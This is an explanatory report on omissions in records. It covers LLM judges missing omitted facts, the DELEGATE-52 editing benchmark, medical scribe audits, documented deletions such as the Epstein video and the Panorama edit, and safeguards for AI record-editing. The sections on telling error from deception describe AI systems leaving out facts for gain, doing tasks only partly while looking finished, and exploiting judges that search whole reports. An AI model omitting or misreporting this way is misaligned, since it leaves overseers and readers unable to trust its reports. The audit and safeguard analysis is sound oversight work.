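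The checker's explanations were more reliable than one would expect from its false alarm rate. It flagged 45 of the notes with a confirmed omission, and for 34 of these it appeared to name the fact that the earlier review had found missing.

#### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Fact-by-fact checking misses a deletion when the note states the same fact elsewhere. Suppose a doctor feels a lump and the note records it under both "Examination" and "Assessment". If someone deletes it from "Examination", the examination appears normal, but a judge that searches the whole note for the lump will find it under "Assessment" and report nothing missing.

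The main tests included 57 such cases. The four-step checker caught none of them, and the single prompt caught four (7%), about the same as its false alarm rate on complete notes. With Gemini as the judge, a version of the checker rated these notes below their complete versions somewhat more often than chance (0.64), but its rule for flagging notes still caught none.

In 61 pairs in the full benchmark, the note still contained the fact elsewhere, so the judge was arguably right not to report an omission. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of these pairs the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who read only the examination section would be misled. In 37 of the 61, however, the fact was still in the assessment or the plan, so a doctor who read the whole note could find it. These cases lose less information than a complete removal, so missing them is less serious.

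A checker that searches a whole report can miss an omission from one section if the information appears in another. Such misses would matter more if someone were trying to deceive. A manager could leave a blocked exit out of his report's list of hazards, where an inspector would look for it, and mention it in the notes on parking. The checker would find the warning there and pass the report. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

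### Do people also miss omissions more often than errors?

Unlike the judges, physicians seem to miss omissions about as often as factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

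This differs from the CT scans, where radiologists who knew about the tampering found removed tumours much less often than added ones. One possible reason is that a physician knows what a message to a patient should say and can notice when part is missing, whereas nothing about a healthy-looking lung suggests it should have a tumour.

People's results also vary with the task. In other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about 50% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in written reports found 62% on average, with a range of 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it often leaves a broken sentence. None of these studies tested the removal of facts that still appear elsewhere in the document, so people may miss those omissions as often as the AI judges do.

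## Studies of AI systems that leave things out when they edit or report

If reviewers miss most omissions, it is important to know how often AI systems leave things out. In a test of repeated editing, three of the strongest models of early 2026 lost or damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. AI medical scribes also often leave facts out of their notes. Most of these losses look accidental, but the studies gave the AI systems no reason to hide anything. They are therefore weak evidence about deceptive omission, which needs separate tests.

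### Content lost over repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, built from pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, the warehouse manager might ask an AI system to split the door log into one file per visitor, then later to merge the files back into a single log in order of time. If the system makes no mistakes, the merged log will match the original entry for entry. The original therefore serves as a reference copy, and nobody has to write a correct answer for each task.

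The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into a file for each type of expense and then merges the files by date. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 19 models carry out ten pairs of edits in a row on each set. The model made each edit in a new session, with the current documents and the new instruction but no record of its earlier work. It also received related documents that it didn't need.

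Software then compared the content of the result with the original's. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score a lot. The table shows how much content five of the models preserved. A critical failure is a pair of edits that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
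|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 62% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 19% | 15% | 96% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly.

Critical failures caused between 80% and 98% of each model's total loss, so a typical document survived several edits nearly intact and then lost a large part of its content at once. An early spot check is therefore unreliable. GPT-5.4 had its first critical failure in the first pair of edits in 14% of runs, and later in another 41%. If a manager checked the log after the first pair and found no critical failure, there would still be about an even chance of one by the end.

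#### Deleted content and damaged content

Laban and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from deletion. Suppose the door log has 100 entries, 90 come back, and the overall score is 70%. The ten missing entries account for 10 points of the loss. The other 20 points come from errors in the entries that remain, which Laban and colleagues call corruption.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on the scores above, GPT-4o therefore lost roughly 60 points through deletion and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 6 or 7, though these are rough estimates because the split covers only 38 of the 52 fields. Stronger models lost less overall and also seem to delete much less.

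However, counting entries can miss a deletion. If a model drops the woman's entry from the log and invents another, the log still has 100 entries and the whole loss counts as corruption. Dropping the word "not" from an entry also counts as corruption, because the entry is still there. When Laban and colleagues instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up 28% of them for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a much smaller difference.

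They suggest that users may notice deletion more readily than corruption because the document gets shorter. That is plausible if a log shrinks by a third, but hardly anyone would notice one missing line. A text-comparison program would help less than usual, because splitting and merging a log moves most of its lines even when nothing is lost.

#### What makes the losses worse

After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Its score rose from 72% to 78% when Laban and colleagues removed irrelevant documents. Letting the model use tools, such as running code to change a file, lowered the score slightly, from 72% to 68%.

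The tools were basic, though. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial products can reduce such losses with extra checks and specialised software. It gives no scores for such a product. The benefit would also depend on what does the checking, since LLM judges are poor at noticing omissions. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the edited documents, its ratings matched the benchmark's scores only loosely and tended to be too high.

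Image models did much worse in a small trial by Laban and colleagues, who gave nine of them similar chains of edits. None scored above 65% for preservation after two edits, and the best scored only about 30% after 20. Someone who asks an AI editor for a small repair to the warehouse photograph could unintentionally lose other details.

All 19 text models now have successors, which seem to have no published DELEGATE-52 scores. These later models may do much better. GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table, had a final score nearly five times as high. But the problem has not disappeared. *WordEval* (2026), a November benchmark of editing in Microsoft Word, tested whether eight AI systems made the requested change and preserved the rest of the document. Many still struggled with single operations, and even the best did worse when combining several. The documents were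 artificial, and the scores don't measure how much content an ordinary user would lose.

### Facts missing from medical notes

DELEGATE-52 includes only edits that a model can reverse, which rules out summaries. For these, the best evidence comes from AI medical scribes.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes using scripts made from 11 real consultations. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while one of the scribes listened, then checked its draft notes for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, averaging 2.5 and 1.5 omissions per note.

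Other audits by people found similar shares of omissions. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five products, and 76% of the errors were omissions. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) found that 86% were, though they tested a general chatbot rather than a scribe that doctors were using.

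Most omissions are minor, but they are so common that they still make up most of the serious errors. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products on eight acted consultations and had four doctors rate each error. The doctors considered 5.3% of the omissions serious, compared with about 18% of the false or invented statements. Out of every 1,000 errors, about 838 would be omissions, 44 of them serious, and 161 would be false or invented statements, 29 of them serious, so omissions would account for 60% of the serious errors.

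AI scribes don't always omit more than they invent. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, ten of them omissions. The task may have helped, because a medication history has a known set of details, such as the name and strength of each drug, and a missing one is easy to notice.

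#### A census of three products

The largest of these audits reached a very different figure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models did most of the checking:

1. One model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model judged 5,898 of these important enough to examine further.
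3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third model settled their disagreements.

This left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. The products had no patient records to draw on, which probably inflated that percentage. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, it falls to 24.8%.

Omissions made up only 23% of the errors. Fox and colleagues argue that audits can differ this much because of how they count. To test part of this explanation, they had one of the models rejudge the possible errors in a fifth of the notes, telling it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It kept 79% of them, compared with 9% when it was told to reject any it could defensibly reject. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

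An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge errors. But the lenient standard raised the share of omissions only to 28%, far below the 54% to 86% in the audits by people. A reviewer who accepts most of the proposed errors will end up with roughly the same mix as was proposed, and only 22% of the proposed errors came from the search for omissions. The gap is therefore less likely to come from the standard than from the products or the way the errors were found, which Fox and colleagues didn't vary.

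A high share of omissions among a scribe's errors can also mean that it makes few errors of other kinds, so the share of notes that lack something is a more useful measure. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes. They cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues in which doctors reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes. The figures are close, although the two studies used very different methods.

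The census probably counts too few omissions. Its strict reviewers accepted 6% of the proposed omissions but 25% of the proposed inventions, since it is easier to confirm that a statement has no basis than that a missing fact belonged in the note. Two clinicians upheld nearly all the verified errors they checked (20 of 21 for one, 12 of 12 for the other). They also judged all the rejected errors they saw to be real, but they saw only 13, all of which the reviewers had rated important.

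#### How doctors' own notes compare

Doctors also leave things out of their notes. For their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues compared 53 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies, 56% of which were missing facts. Some of those omissions were surely sensible. The comparison used a different standard from the census, so it can't show whether doctors or AI scribes omit more. But the finding means that an AI system's omission rate is hard to interpret without a human rate measured in the same way.

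### Patterns in what scribes leave out

One of the three products in the census left out the doctor's working diagnosis too regularly for chance to explain. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but not the illness. Fox and colleagues grouped 53 findings of this kind, representing about 32 separate errors in 22 consultations. All the errors came from this product, and they appeared in both of its note formats.

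Other notes left out advice to stay off work or a patient's answer to a question about allergies. Draper and colleagues warn doctors to check whether medications or details of patients' personal and social circumstances are missing.

AI scribes also drop words that limit a statement. In the census, they recorded an electrocardiogram as performed when it still had to be arranged, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. When one doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, the note recorded the splint as applied.

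These errors resemble selective quotation. Fox and colleagues classify most of them as wrong statements rather than omissions, and other auditors might do the same. Published omission rates may therefore exclude some of the most misleading cuts.

None of these patterns has an obvious beneficiary. The missing diagnoses look like a flaw in one product's design. Draper and colleagues found that a product's summaries were about equally long whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven, so length limits may also play a part. But longer summaries didn't have significantly fewer errors, so space may not be the main problem. Either way, an AI system can repeatedly leave out the same kind of fact without any aim to deceive.

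### Telling an error from a deception

The warehouse manager leaves out the warning about the fire exit because it would harm him. An AI system could also gain from an omission. A company might have trained the system to avoid a subject, or the system might be reporting on its own work and leave out a mistake. The resulting report could be identical to one from a system that lost the fact by accident, so a single report can rarely show whether the omission was motivated.

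The DELEGATE-52 benchmark offers some evidence that most losses were honest failures, in which the model tried to do the task and failed. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It judged that the editing model had attempted all or part of the task in 94% of them, and in 82% of those with the worst scores. But in 17% of all edits, the model had done only part of what the instruction required. The benchmark scores only the documents, so a model that admitted leaving the task unfinished would get the same score as one that claimed to have finished it.

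To distinguish error from deception, an auditor can check whether the omissions favour one side, whether they change with the system's incentives, and whether the system's reasoning contains the missing fact.

#### Omissions that favour one side

Suppose an AI system writes reports on 200 inspections. Each inspection produced one fact that helps the manager and one equally important fact that harms him. The system leaves out 20 of the helpful facts and 60 of the harmful ones. If each omitted fact were equally likely to be helpful or harmful, a split at least this favourable to the manager would happen about once in 230,000 times.

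The auditor could then be confident that the omissions were lopsided, but not that the system meant to help the manager. Perhaps people mention problems late in an inspection or in vague terms, and the system tends to drop late or vague remarks. The product that lost so many diagnoses had a strong pattern of omissions without any such aim. To rule out these explanations, the auditor would have to match the two kinds of fact for position, length and wording as well as importance.

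The test also needs many reports. A single omission that helps the manager is no evidence of bias, since half of all random omissions would help the manager. Even five omissions out of five would all help the manager by chance about 3% of the time.

Auditors can use the same approach to look for suppressed subjects by asking matched questions about a sensitive event and a similar one that isn't sensitive. Like a black bar on a document, an open refusal to answer shouldn't count as deceptive omission.

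#### Omissions that change with incentives

A stronger test keeps the inspection the same and changes what depends on the report. Researchers could tell the system in 100 runs that the warehouse can reopen only if the report lists no hazards, and in another 100 that the report will go into an archive. If the system leaves out the warning in 30 of the first 100 runs and 10 of the second, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 31.

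Because only the stakes differ, the auditor can conclude that they affected the omissions. But about 10 of the 30 omissions would probably have happened anyway, and the auditor can't tell from the test which ones. The test also doesn't show why the stakes mattered. The system may have tried to mislead the reader, or it may have taken the remark about reopening as a request for a favourable report.

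The studies of accidental loss suggest two controls for such a test. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 lost more content when it was given irrelevant documents, so both sets of instructions should be equally long and equally distracting. The census found that a reviewer's instructions can change an error count more than eightfold, so the same reviewer should judge all 200 reports by the same standard, without knowing which set each came from.

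Incentives can also arise by accident during training. Laban and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for restoring the original document could learn not to edit it at all. It would get a perfect score even if it had no concept of misleading anyone, and a user who didn't look closely might believe that the work had been done. An auditor who changed the incentives only in the written instructions could miss this behavior, because the model might act the same way in both sets of runs.

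#### Omissions that contradict the system's reasoning

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning mentions the woman's warning and the final report doesn't, the auditor knows that the model found the fact. This rules out the common error of mishearing or overlooking something. Most of the scribe audits can't rule that out, because they compare only the conversation with the finished note.

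The omission may still be justified. Fox and colleagues sampled 40 omissions that their strict reviewers had rejected, and the most common reason for rejection, given in 17 cases, was that the missing fact wasn't important enough. An auditor therefore has to compare the missing fact with the facts the system kept. If a report mentions a flickering lamp but not a blocked exit, lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission.

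The model's written reasoning sometimes includes a motive for the omission. A note such as "mentioning the exit would delay the reopening" is much stronger evidence of deception than a mention of the exit alone. But written reasoning may not be a full or accurate account of what led to the model's answer. Another program may also have removed the sentence after the model wrote it, so the auditor should compare the model's output with the version that reached the reader.

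If the model's reasoning never mentions the warning, the model may have overlooked it, or training may have led it to avoid the subject at every stage. The auditor can then ask directly, in the same session, whether anyone reported a problem with the exits. A correct answer shows that the model could still retrieve the fact when asked. A false denial adds a false statement to the omission, but it could still be an honest mistake unless the model's reasoning contains the correct answer.

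## Cases in which deleted evidence came to light

People who investigate a real deletion usually have only one file and an explanation from whoever released it, whereas an auditor can run an AI system 200 times. In six recent cases, investigators mostly discovered what was missing by comparing the file with another copy or with what they already knew. Content Credentials, watermarks and forensic detectors seem to have played no part in any of these cases.

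### The Epstein prison video

In July 2025 the US government released nearly 11 hours of security video from the jail where Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, died in August 2019. A memo from the Department of Justice and the FBI called the footage "full raw" and cited it to support the finding that Epstein killed himself, because nobody could be seen entering his part of the jail overnight.

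Viewers soon noticed that the on-screen clock jumped from 11:58:58 pm to midnight. On 8 July, the day after the release, Attorney General Pam Bondi said the jail's old recording system lost a minute every night when it reset.

The technology magazine WIRED had two forensics experts examine the file's metadata. According to PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025), the experts found traces of the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro and the names of two source clips. The metadata listed the clips under "Ingredients", a term C2PA also uses, but it was ordinary, unsigned metadata.

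An anonymous researcher then took the analysis further. In WIRED's second article on the file, *The FBI's Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video Had Nearly 3 Minutes Cut Out*, Mehrotra reports that the first clip was 4 hours, 19 minutes and 16 seconds long, but the released video used only the first 4 hours, 16 minutes and 23 seconds. Someone had trimmed about 2 minutes and 53 seconds from the end, exactly where the clock jumped.

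If the clip had continued in real time, the trimmed part would have run from 11:58:58 to about 12:01:51 and covered the whole missing minute. Mehrotra warned that the cut didn't prove the trimmed part contained that minute. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told WIRED that he would reject the file as court evidence and ask for a direct export from the original system. But he said the edits might have an innocent cause, such as converting the video to another format.

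On 2 September a committee of the US House of Representatives released another copy, which included the missing minute. CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* describes nothing unusual in it. A man, probably a member of staff finishing his shift, leaves the guard desk and walks towards the exit. The jail's system had recorded the minute, so Bondi's explanation was wrong.

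FBI documents released in 2026 give a different explanation, according to CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved*. The FBI had authorised the destruction of its master copy in June 2024. When the Justice Department needed the video the following year, an agent played another copy from a recorder of the kind used in the jail and captured the screen. The agent couldn't capture the last 62 seconds before midnight. Bondi's statement seems to have come from an FBI video specialist's suggestion that the jail's system had caused the gap, though the specialist couldn't test this. The trimmed 2 minutes and 53 seconds were "padding", spare time at the end of a screen recording.

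The names of the source clips fit this account. They look like starting times, 16:35:21 and 21:12:48, and the 4 hours and 37 minutes between them are just long enough to record the first clip at normal speed. (The names are dated 22 May 2025, whereas CBS News gives the date of the recording as 21 May.)

The metadata therefore revealed a real cut, but one that apparently removed nothing of interest. The missing minute had never been in the edited clips, so no analysis of the editing could have found it. If the software had signed its edit history and logged the cut as "c2pa.trimmed", investigators would have had a more trustworthy record of the cut, but it would have been just as misleading.

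CBS News notes that the committee's copy lacks metadata, has 4 frames a second instead of about 30, and has a much lower resolution than the FBI's version. Experts thought the export from the recorder might explain the poor quality. Picture quality is a weak guide to which copy is closer to the original, because a screen recording can save an old, low-resolution video at the full resolution of a modern screen.

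### The BBC's edit of a speech

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme Panorama showed part of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. In the clip he appeared to tell the crowd that he would walk to the Capitol with them "and we fight. We fight like hell".

Trump had spoken the first passage 15 minutes into the speech and the second 54 minutes later, according to an internal memo by Michael Prescott, an outside adviser to the BBC's standards committee, quoted by the political blog Guido Fawkes. The clip used three quotes from these two parts of the speech (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) reports that it lasted 12 seconds. The clip omitted Trump's call to demonstrate peacefully, which DW notes was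 in the same speech.

Every word in the clip was genuine, and viewers had little reason to suspect a cut. *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the programme received no complaints when it was broadcast. Prescott watched it and thought it unbalanced. He passed his concern to David Grossman, a former BBC correspondent, whose review became the basis for the memo, according to Prolific North's *BBC "not biased" and Trump "probably not" harmed by Panorama edits*. The full speech was public, so anyone could have checked the clip against it in the same way.

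The standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025 but took no formal action. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, gave the lack of significant audience feedback as one reason in a letter to members of parliament, which the BBC published. This was a poor test, because viewers can't complain about a cut they don't notice. When the memo leaked in November, about a year after the broadcast, more than 500 complaints arrived within about a week. The BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned.

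The join doesn't show why the editors made it. BBC News told the committee that the aim was to convey the speech's message and help viewers understand how Trump's supporters had received it. Shah accepted that the clip gave the impression of a direct call for violent action and apologised for an "error of judgement". Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion, and the BBC denies defaming him. In November 2026 a federal judge let the claim proceed without ruling on its merits, according to the Associated Press's *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

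Viewers needed to know that 54 minutes separated the two passages. A caption or a brief fade between them would at least have signalled a break. A signed edit history would not have helped much, because documentaries consist largely of short extracts and "c2pa.trimmed" would appear many times in the history of an honest one.

### People and features missing from photographs

On 23 September 2026 President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at an air base near Washington, then posted a photograph of the two of them on his social network Truth Social. By the next day, people were asking why his wife wasn't in the picture and commenting on a woman who appeared behind him, according to Raw Story's *'Where's Melania?' Trump pic raises eyebrows* (2026). On 25 September the Danish newspaper B.T. printed the picture beside a genuine one by Brendan Smialowski of the news agency AFP. Madsen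 (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, pointed out that several details in Trump's picture didn't match reality.

Reports disagree about what the editor removed:

- gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) describes an official replaced with Harp, an aide to Trump.
- Abravanel (2026), in *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo*, identifies the official as Monica Crowley, the US Chief of Protocol, and describes the altered figure as a younger woman who resembles Harp.
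- The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that both presidents' wives appear to have been removed, leaving only Harp.

A second photograph of an event can settle such a dispute only if it shows the same moment from the same position. Otherwise it proves who was at the air base, but someone missing from the posted picture may have been standing outside the frame.

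Experts also noticed odd lighting, skin tones and edges around the substituted woman, according to gen-ai.news. These flaws were all in the added figure, so the editor would have avoided them by painting empty tarmac over the official instead. Nobody has confirmed which software the editor used.

#### The Stanford banners

The same month, students at Stanford University discovered that banners on their campus showed an altered photograph of three students in a dining hall. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Stanford takes down AI-altered student image from campus banners* that an AI-generated Black woman had replaced Billy Ramirez, who is Latino. The edit also made the other two students look slimmer and changed their faces. The picture attracted attention when students shared it alongside the original.

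Stanford confirmed that someone had used AI to alter the photograph, said that both the alteration and the failure to disclose it broke university policy, and took the banners down. It did not say who made the changes or why. A watermark such as SynthID might have shown that AI had altered the picture, but not that Ramirez had been in the original. His fellow students had the original, and he knew he had been there.

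#### The newsletter photograph and the BBC Wales tests

Rhiannon Morgan, a Welsh woman with a rare genetic skin condition, noticed that the redness and the hard skin on her hands had disappeared from a photograph of her in a workplace newsletter. A stranger would almost certainly have missed the change. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that someone had apparently used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design software company Canva said that its product doesn't retouch photographs automatically and that it was looking into the case. If both statements are right, something else must have smoothed her skin, so it remains uncertain whether an AI tool did this unasked.

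In October 2026, BBC Wales tested five AI systems by giving them photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left other details, such as clothing and hair, unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. When given a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok again removed the differences.

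The testers asked for a change, so the results don't show that AI systems erase such features unprompted. But the prompt, "make this person normal", didn't mention skin or scars, which left each system to determine what "normal" excluded. This limits the value of recording prompts in an edit history, which C2PA allows. A reader who saw only the finished picture and the prompt would know that something about the person had changed, but not what.

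### Changed health data and the archives that exposed it

In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs changed a dataset on veterans' use of health care for the first time since 2022. It renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same change in the dataset's title and description. Nearly two months later the dataset's change log was still empty, according to *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in The Lancet.

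Their study covered datasets from that department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 20 January and 25 March 2025. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, Freilich and Kesselheim compared an archived copy of each dataset's wording with the current version, using Microsoft Word's comparison tool and checking the results by hand.

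Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes the main results:

| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Compared | 232 |
| Substantially altered | 114 (49%) |
| Altered, with "gender" changed to "sex" | 106 |
| Altered in how the data were classified, such as column headings | 89 |
| Altered only in descriptions, such as tags or introductions | 25 |
| Altered, with a note or log entry about the change | 15 |

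The agencies gave readers no sign of the change in 99 of the 114 altered datasets (87%). They didn't explain the changes, though Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that they may have been following a presidential directive against "gender ideology". The study came out in July, three and a half to five and a half months after the changes it covers, most of which the agencies made in March.

Changing a column's label from "gender" to "sex" makes it inaccurate if the survey asked people for their gender. But in about a quarter of the altered datasets, the change made the descriptions more consistent, because the agency had already used both words for the same data.

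Other changes were plain removals. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, a companion paper that Freilich co-wrote, found that the CDC took down 203 of its 1,519 online datasets between 21 January and 11 February 2025. The paper also describes a dataset on deaths from heart disease that was taken offline for ten days and came back with "gender" changed to "sex". A user who checked only before and after might have missed both the removal and the changed word. *Disappearing Federal Data*, a review by the health policy organisation KFF, found in August 2025 that agencies had also deleted whole variables, mostly on race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity.

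#### Web archives as reference copies

The comparison was possible because the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, had saved earlier versions. Its software saves copies of web pages and records the date of each. The agencies don't control these copies, and the dates show which version came first. Readers have to trust the archive's dates, much as users of a public log rely on outside witnesses.

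The main weakness of web archives is incomplete coverage. Many federal datasets had no archived copy, so The Journalist's Resource notes that the 232 datasets may not be representative. A web archive also can only date a change to the interval between two saved copies. If it saved a page in January and next in April, the change could have happened on any day in between.

The study tracked only words, so it would have missed a deleted row of figures if the headings had stayed the same. Archived copies of the data themselves would also allow checks for missing figures. Several groups began making such copies in 2025, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab has released more than 311,000 datasets.

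### How the cases compare

The Epstein video has two rows because different people found the gap and the trim by different means.

| Case | What was missing | Who noticed | Route | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein video, gap | 62 seconds | Viewers | Trace in the file (clock), then another copy | About a day; eight weeks to see the contents |
| Epstein video, trim | 2 min 53 s, described as padding | Forensics experts and an anonymous researcher | File history (ordinary metadata) | About a week |
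| Panorama | 54 minutes between two passages | A BBC adviser | Reference copy | About a year |
| Trump and Xi | An official, or by one account two wives | Social media users and journalists | Reference copy and visible traces | One or two days |
| Stanford banners | A student | Students | Reference copy | Unclear |
| Newsletter | Signs of a skin condition | The woman in the picture | Her own knowledge | Unclear |
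| Health datasets | The original wording | Two researchers | Reference copies (web archive) | Three and a half to five and a half months |

This table lists only the removals people have discovered, so it isn't evidence that removals usually come to light. Suppose editors remove evidence from 1,000 files, and copies of 100 of the originals survive where someone could find them. If people check half of those copies, 50 removals become known and 950 don't. All 50 known cases would have a surviving copy. The list would look the same if editors had removed evidence from another 10,000 files and no copies of those originals had survived. The Soviet retouching, too, is known because prints of the originals survived abroad.

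Known cases also tend to involve careless editors or famous subjects. Someone determined to hide the trim in the Epstein video could have exported it without metadata. Several photographers cover a president's meeting, and many viewers know who should be there, whereas the woman at the warehouse might have been photographed only once.

Selection also makes the absence of detectors from the table weak evidence that they don't work. If a detector flags a patch of wall and no other copy of the image exists, nobody can confirm that a person stood there, so the removal is unlikely to become a well-known case. If another copy exists, investigators hardly need the detector.

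The health study is less affected by this bias because Freilich and Kesselheim checked a whole group of datasets, including 118 that had not been substantially altered. Their 49% figure is a rate for datasets with an archived copy and can't be applied to datasets that nobody archived, where an agency could have made the same changes with much less risk of discovery.

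## Rules and audits for AI systems that edit records

Most of the known removals were discovered because a copy survived by chance where the editor couldn't reach it. An organisation that lets an AI system edit its reports can arrange in advance to keep such a copy, and can set up the editing so that every deletion leaves a trace. US drug manufacturers have been subject to a rule of this kind since 1997. California adopted a much weaker one for AI-written police reports in 2025.

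### Five safeguards and one edit

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A stored original that the AI system can't alter | Nobody can establish what the record used to contain |
| Edits submitted as explicit changes, not as a rewritten file | The system drops a line while working on something else |
| A list of everything deleted, with reasons | Readers can't tell that something is gone, or why |
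| Human approval for deletions above a threshold | The system removes something important and gives a plausible reason |
| A log written by a separate system | The system, or whoever controls it, leaves a deletion out of the log |

Suppose a forklift hits a shelf at a warehouse, and the safety officer writes a 60-sentence incident report. Sentence 23 reads: "A visitor warned that pallets were blocking the east fire exit." The manager asks an AI system to tidy and shorten the report.

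Before the AI system opens the report, a server saves a copy and computes its hash. The system can read this copy, but neither the system nor the manager has permission to change it. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on manufacturing records, similarly recommends giving the right to alter files to people who aren't responsible for the content. Auditors should compare every later version with the saved copy, because losses add up over repeated edits, as they did in DELEGATE-52.

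Storage cost is a weak reason not to keep original text. A 600-word report takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 100,000 originals would fit in 400 megabytes. But a video camera recording at 2 megabits a second fills about 22 gigabytes a day, so a company might reasonably keep the footage for only a few months and its hashes for years, even though a hash can't restore lost footage.

The AI system returns a list of instructions instead of a new report, such as "delete sentence 23" or "in sentence 4, replace 'approximately' with 'about'". Ordinary software applies them and leaves every other sentence exactly as it was. The system can still make a bad choice, but it can't lose a sentence by oversight. A replacement can hide a deletion, though. If sentence 23 began "A visitor toured the building and warned", the system could replace the whole sentence with "A visitor toured the building", removing the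 warning. The software should therefore treat any replacement that drops words as a possible deletion, and refuse any replacement that covers the whole document.

In this case the system proposes nine deletions. The software lists the full text of each one, and the AI system supplies only the reasons. For sentence 23 it gives "duplicates sentence 41". Unlike "not relevant", that reason can be checked, and a reviewer who reads sentence 41 will find that it says only that pallets stood along the east wall. Drug makers follow a similar practice when they reject a test result. According to FDA, the full record still includes the rejected result and the investigation that justified rejecting it.

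The list also makes review easier, because the warning is on the screen and the reviewer only has to decide whether it should be removed.

Requiring approval only for long deletions works badly, because an important sentence can be less than 2% of a report. A better rule would send the safety officer any deletion of text that mentions a hazard, an injury, a warning or a named person, and any deletion of the word "not". The software should also add up deletions across all edits, so that nobody can avoid review by splitting a large cut into small ones. Text should stay in the report unless someone approves its deletion.

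The main objection to this step is reviewer fatigue, which is a serious problem. If a company edits 200 reports a day with nine deletions each, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds per deletion, checking them all takes ten hours. If only one deletion in nine meets the threshold, checking just those takes 67 minutes. However, the software may sort a deletion wrongly. For example, it may miss "the pallets by the east door" because the phrase contains no obvious hazard word, so someone should also check a random sample of the deletions below the threshold.

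A separate service keeps the log and receives each instruction directly from the software that applies it. The service records the time, the account, the approver and the hash of the report before and after. The AI system can't write to this log, and published checkpoints stop the service's operator from quietly dropping an entry. In the example, the safety officer refuses to delete sentence 23 and approves the other eight deletions. The log shows the proposal, the false reason and the refusal. If the manager later cuts the sentence in a word processor, the report's hash will no longer match the last one in the log.

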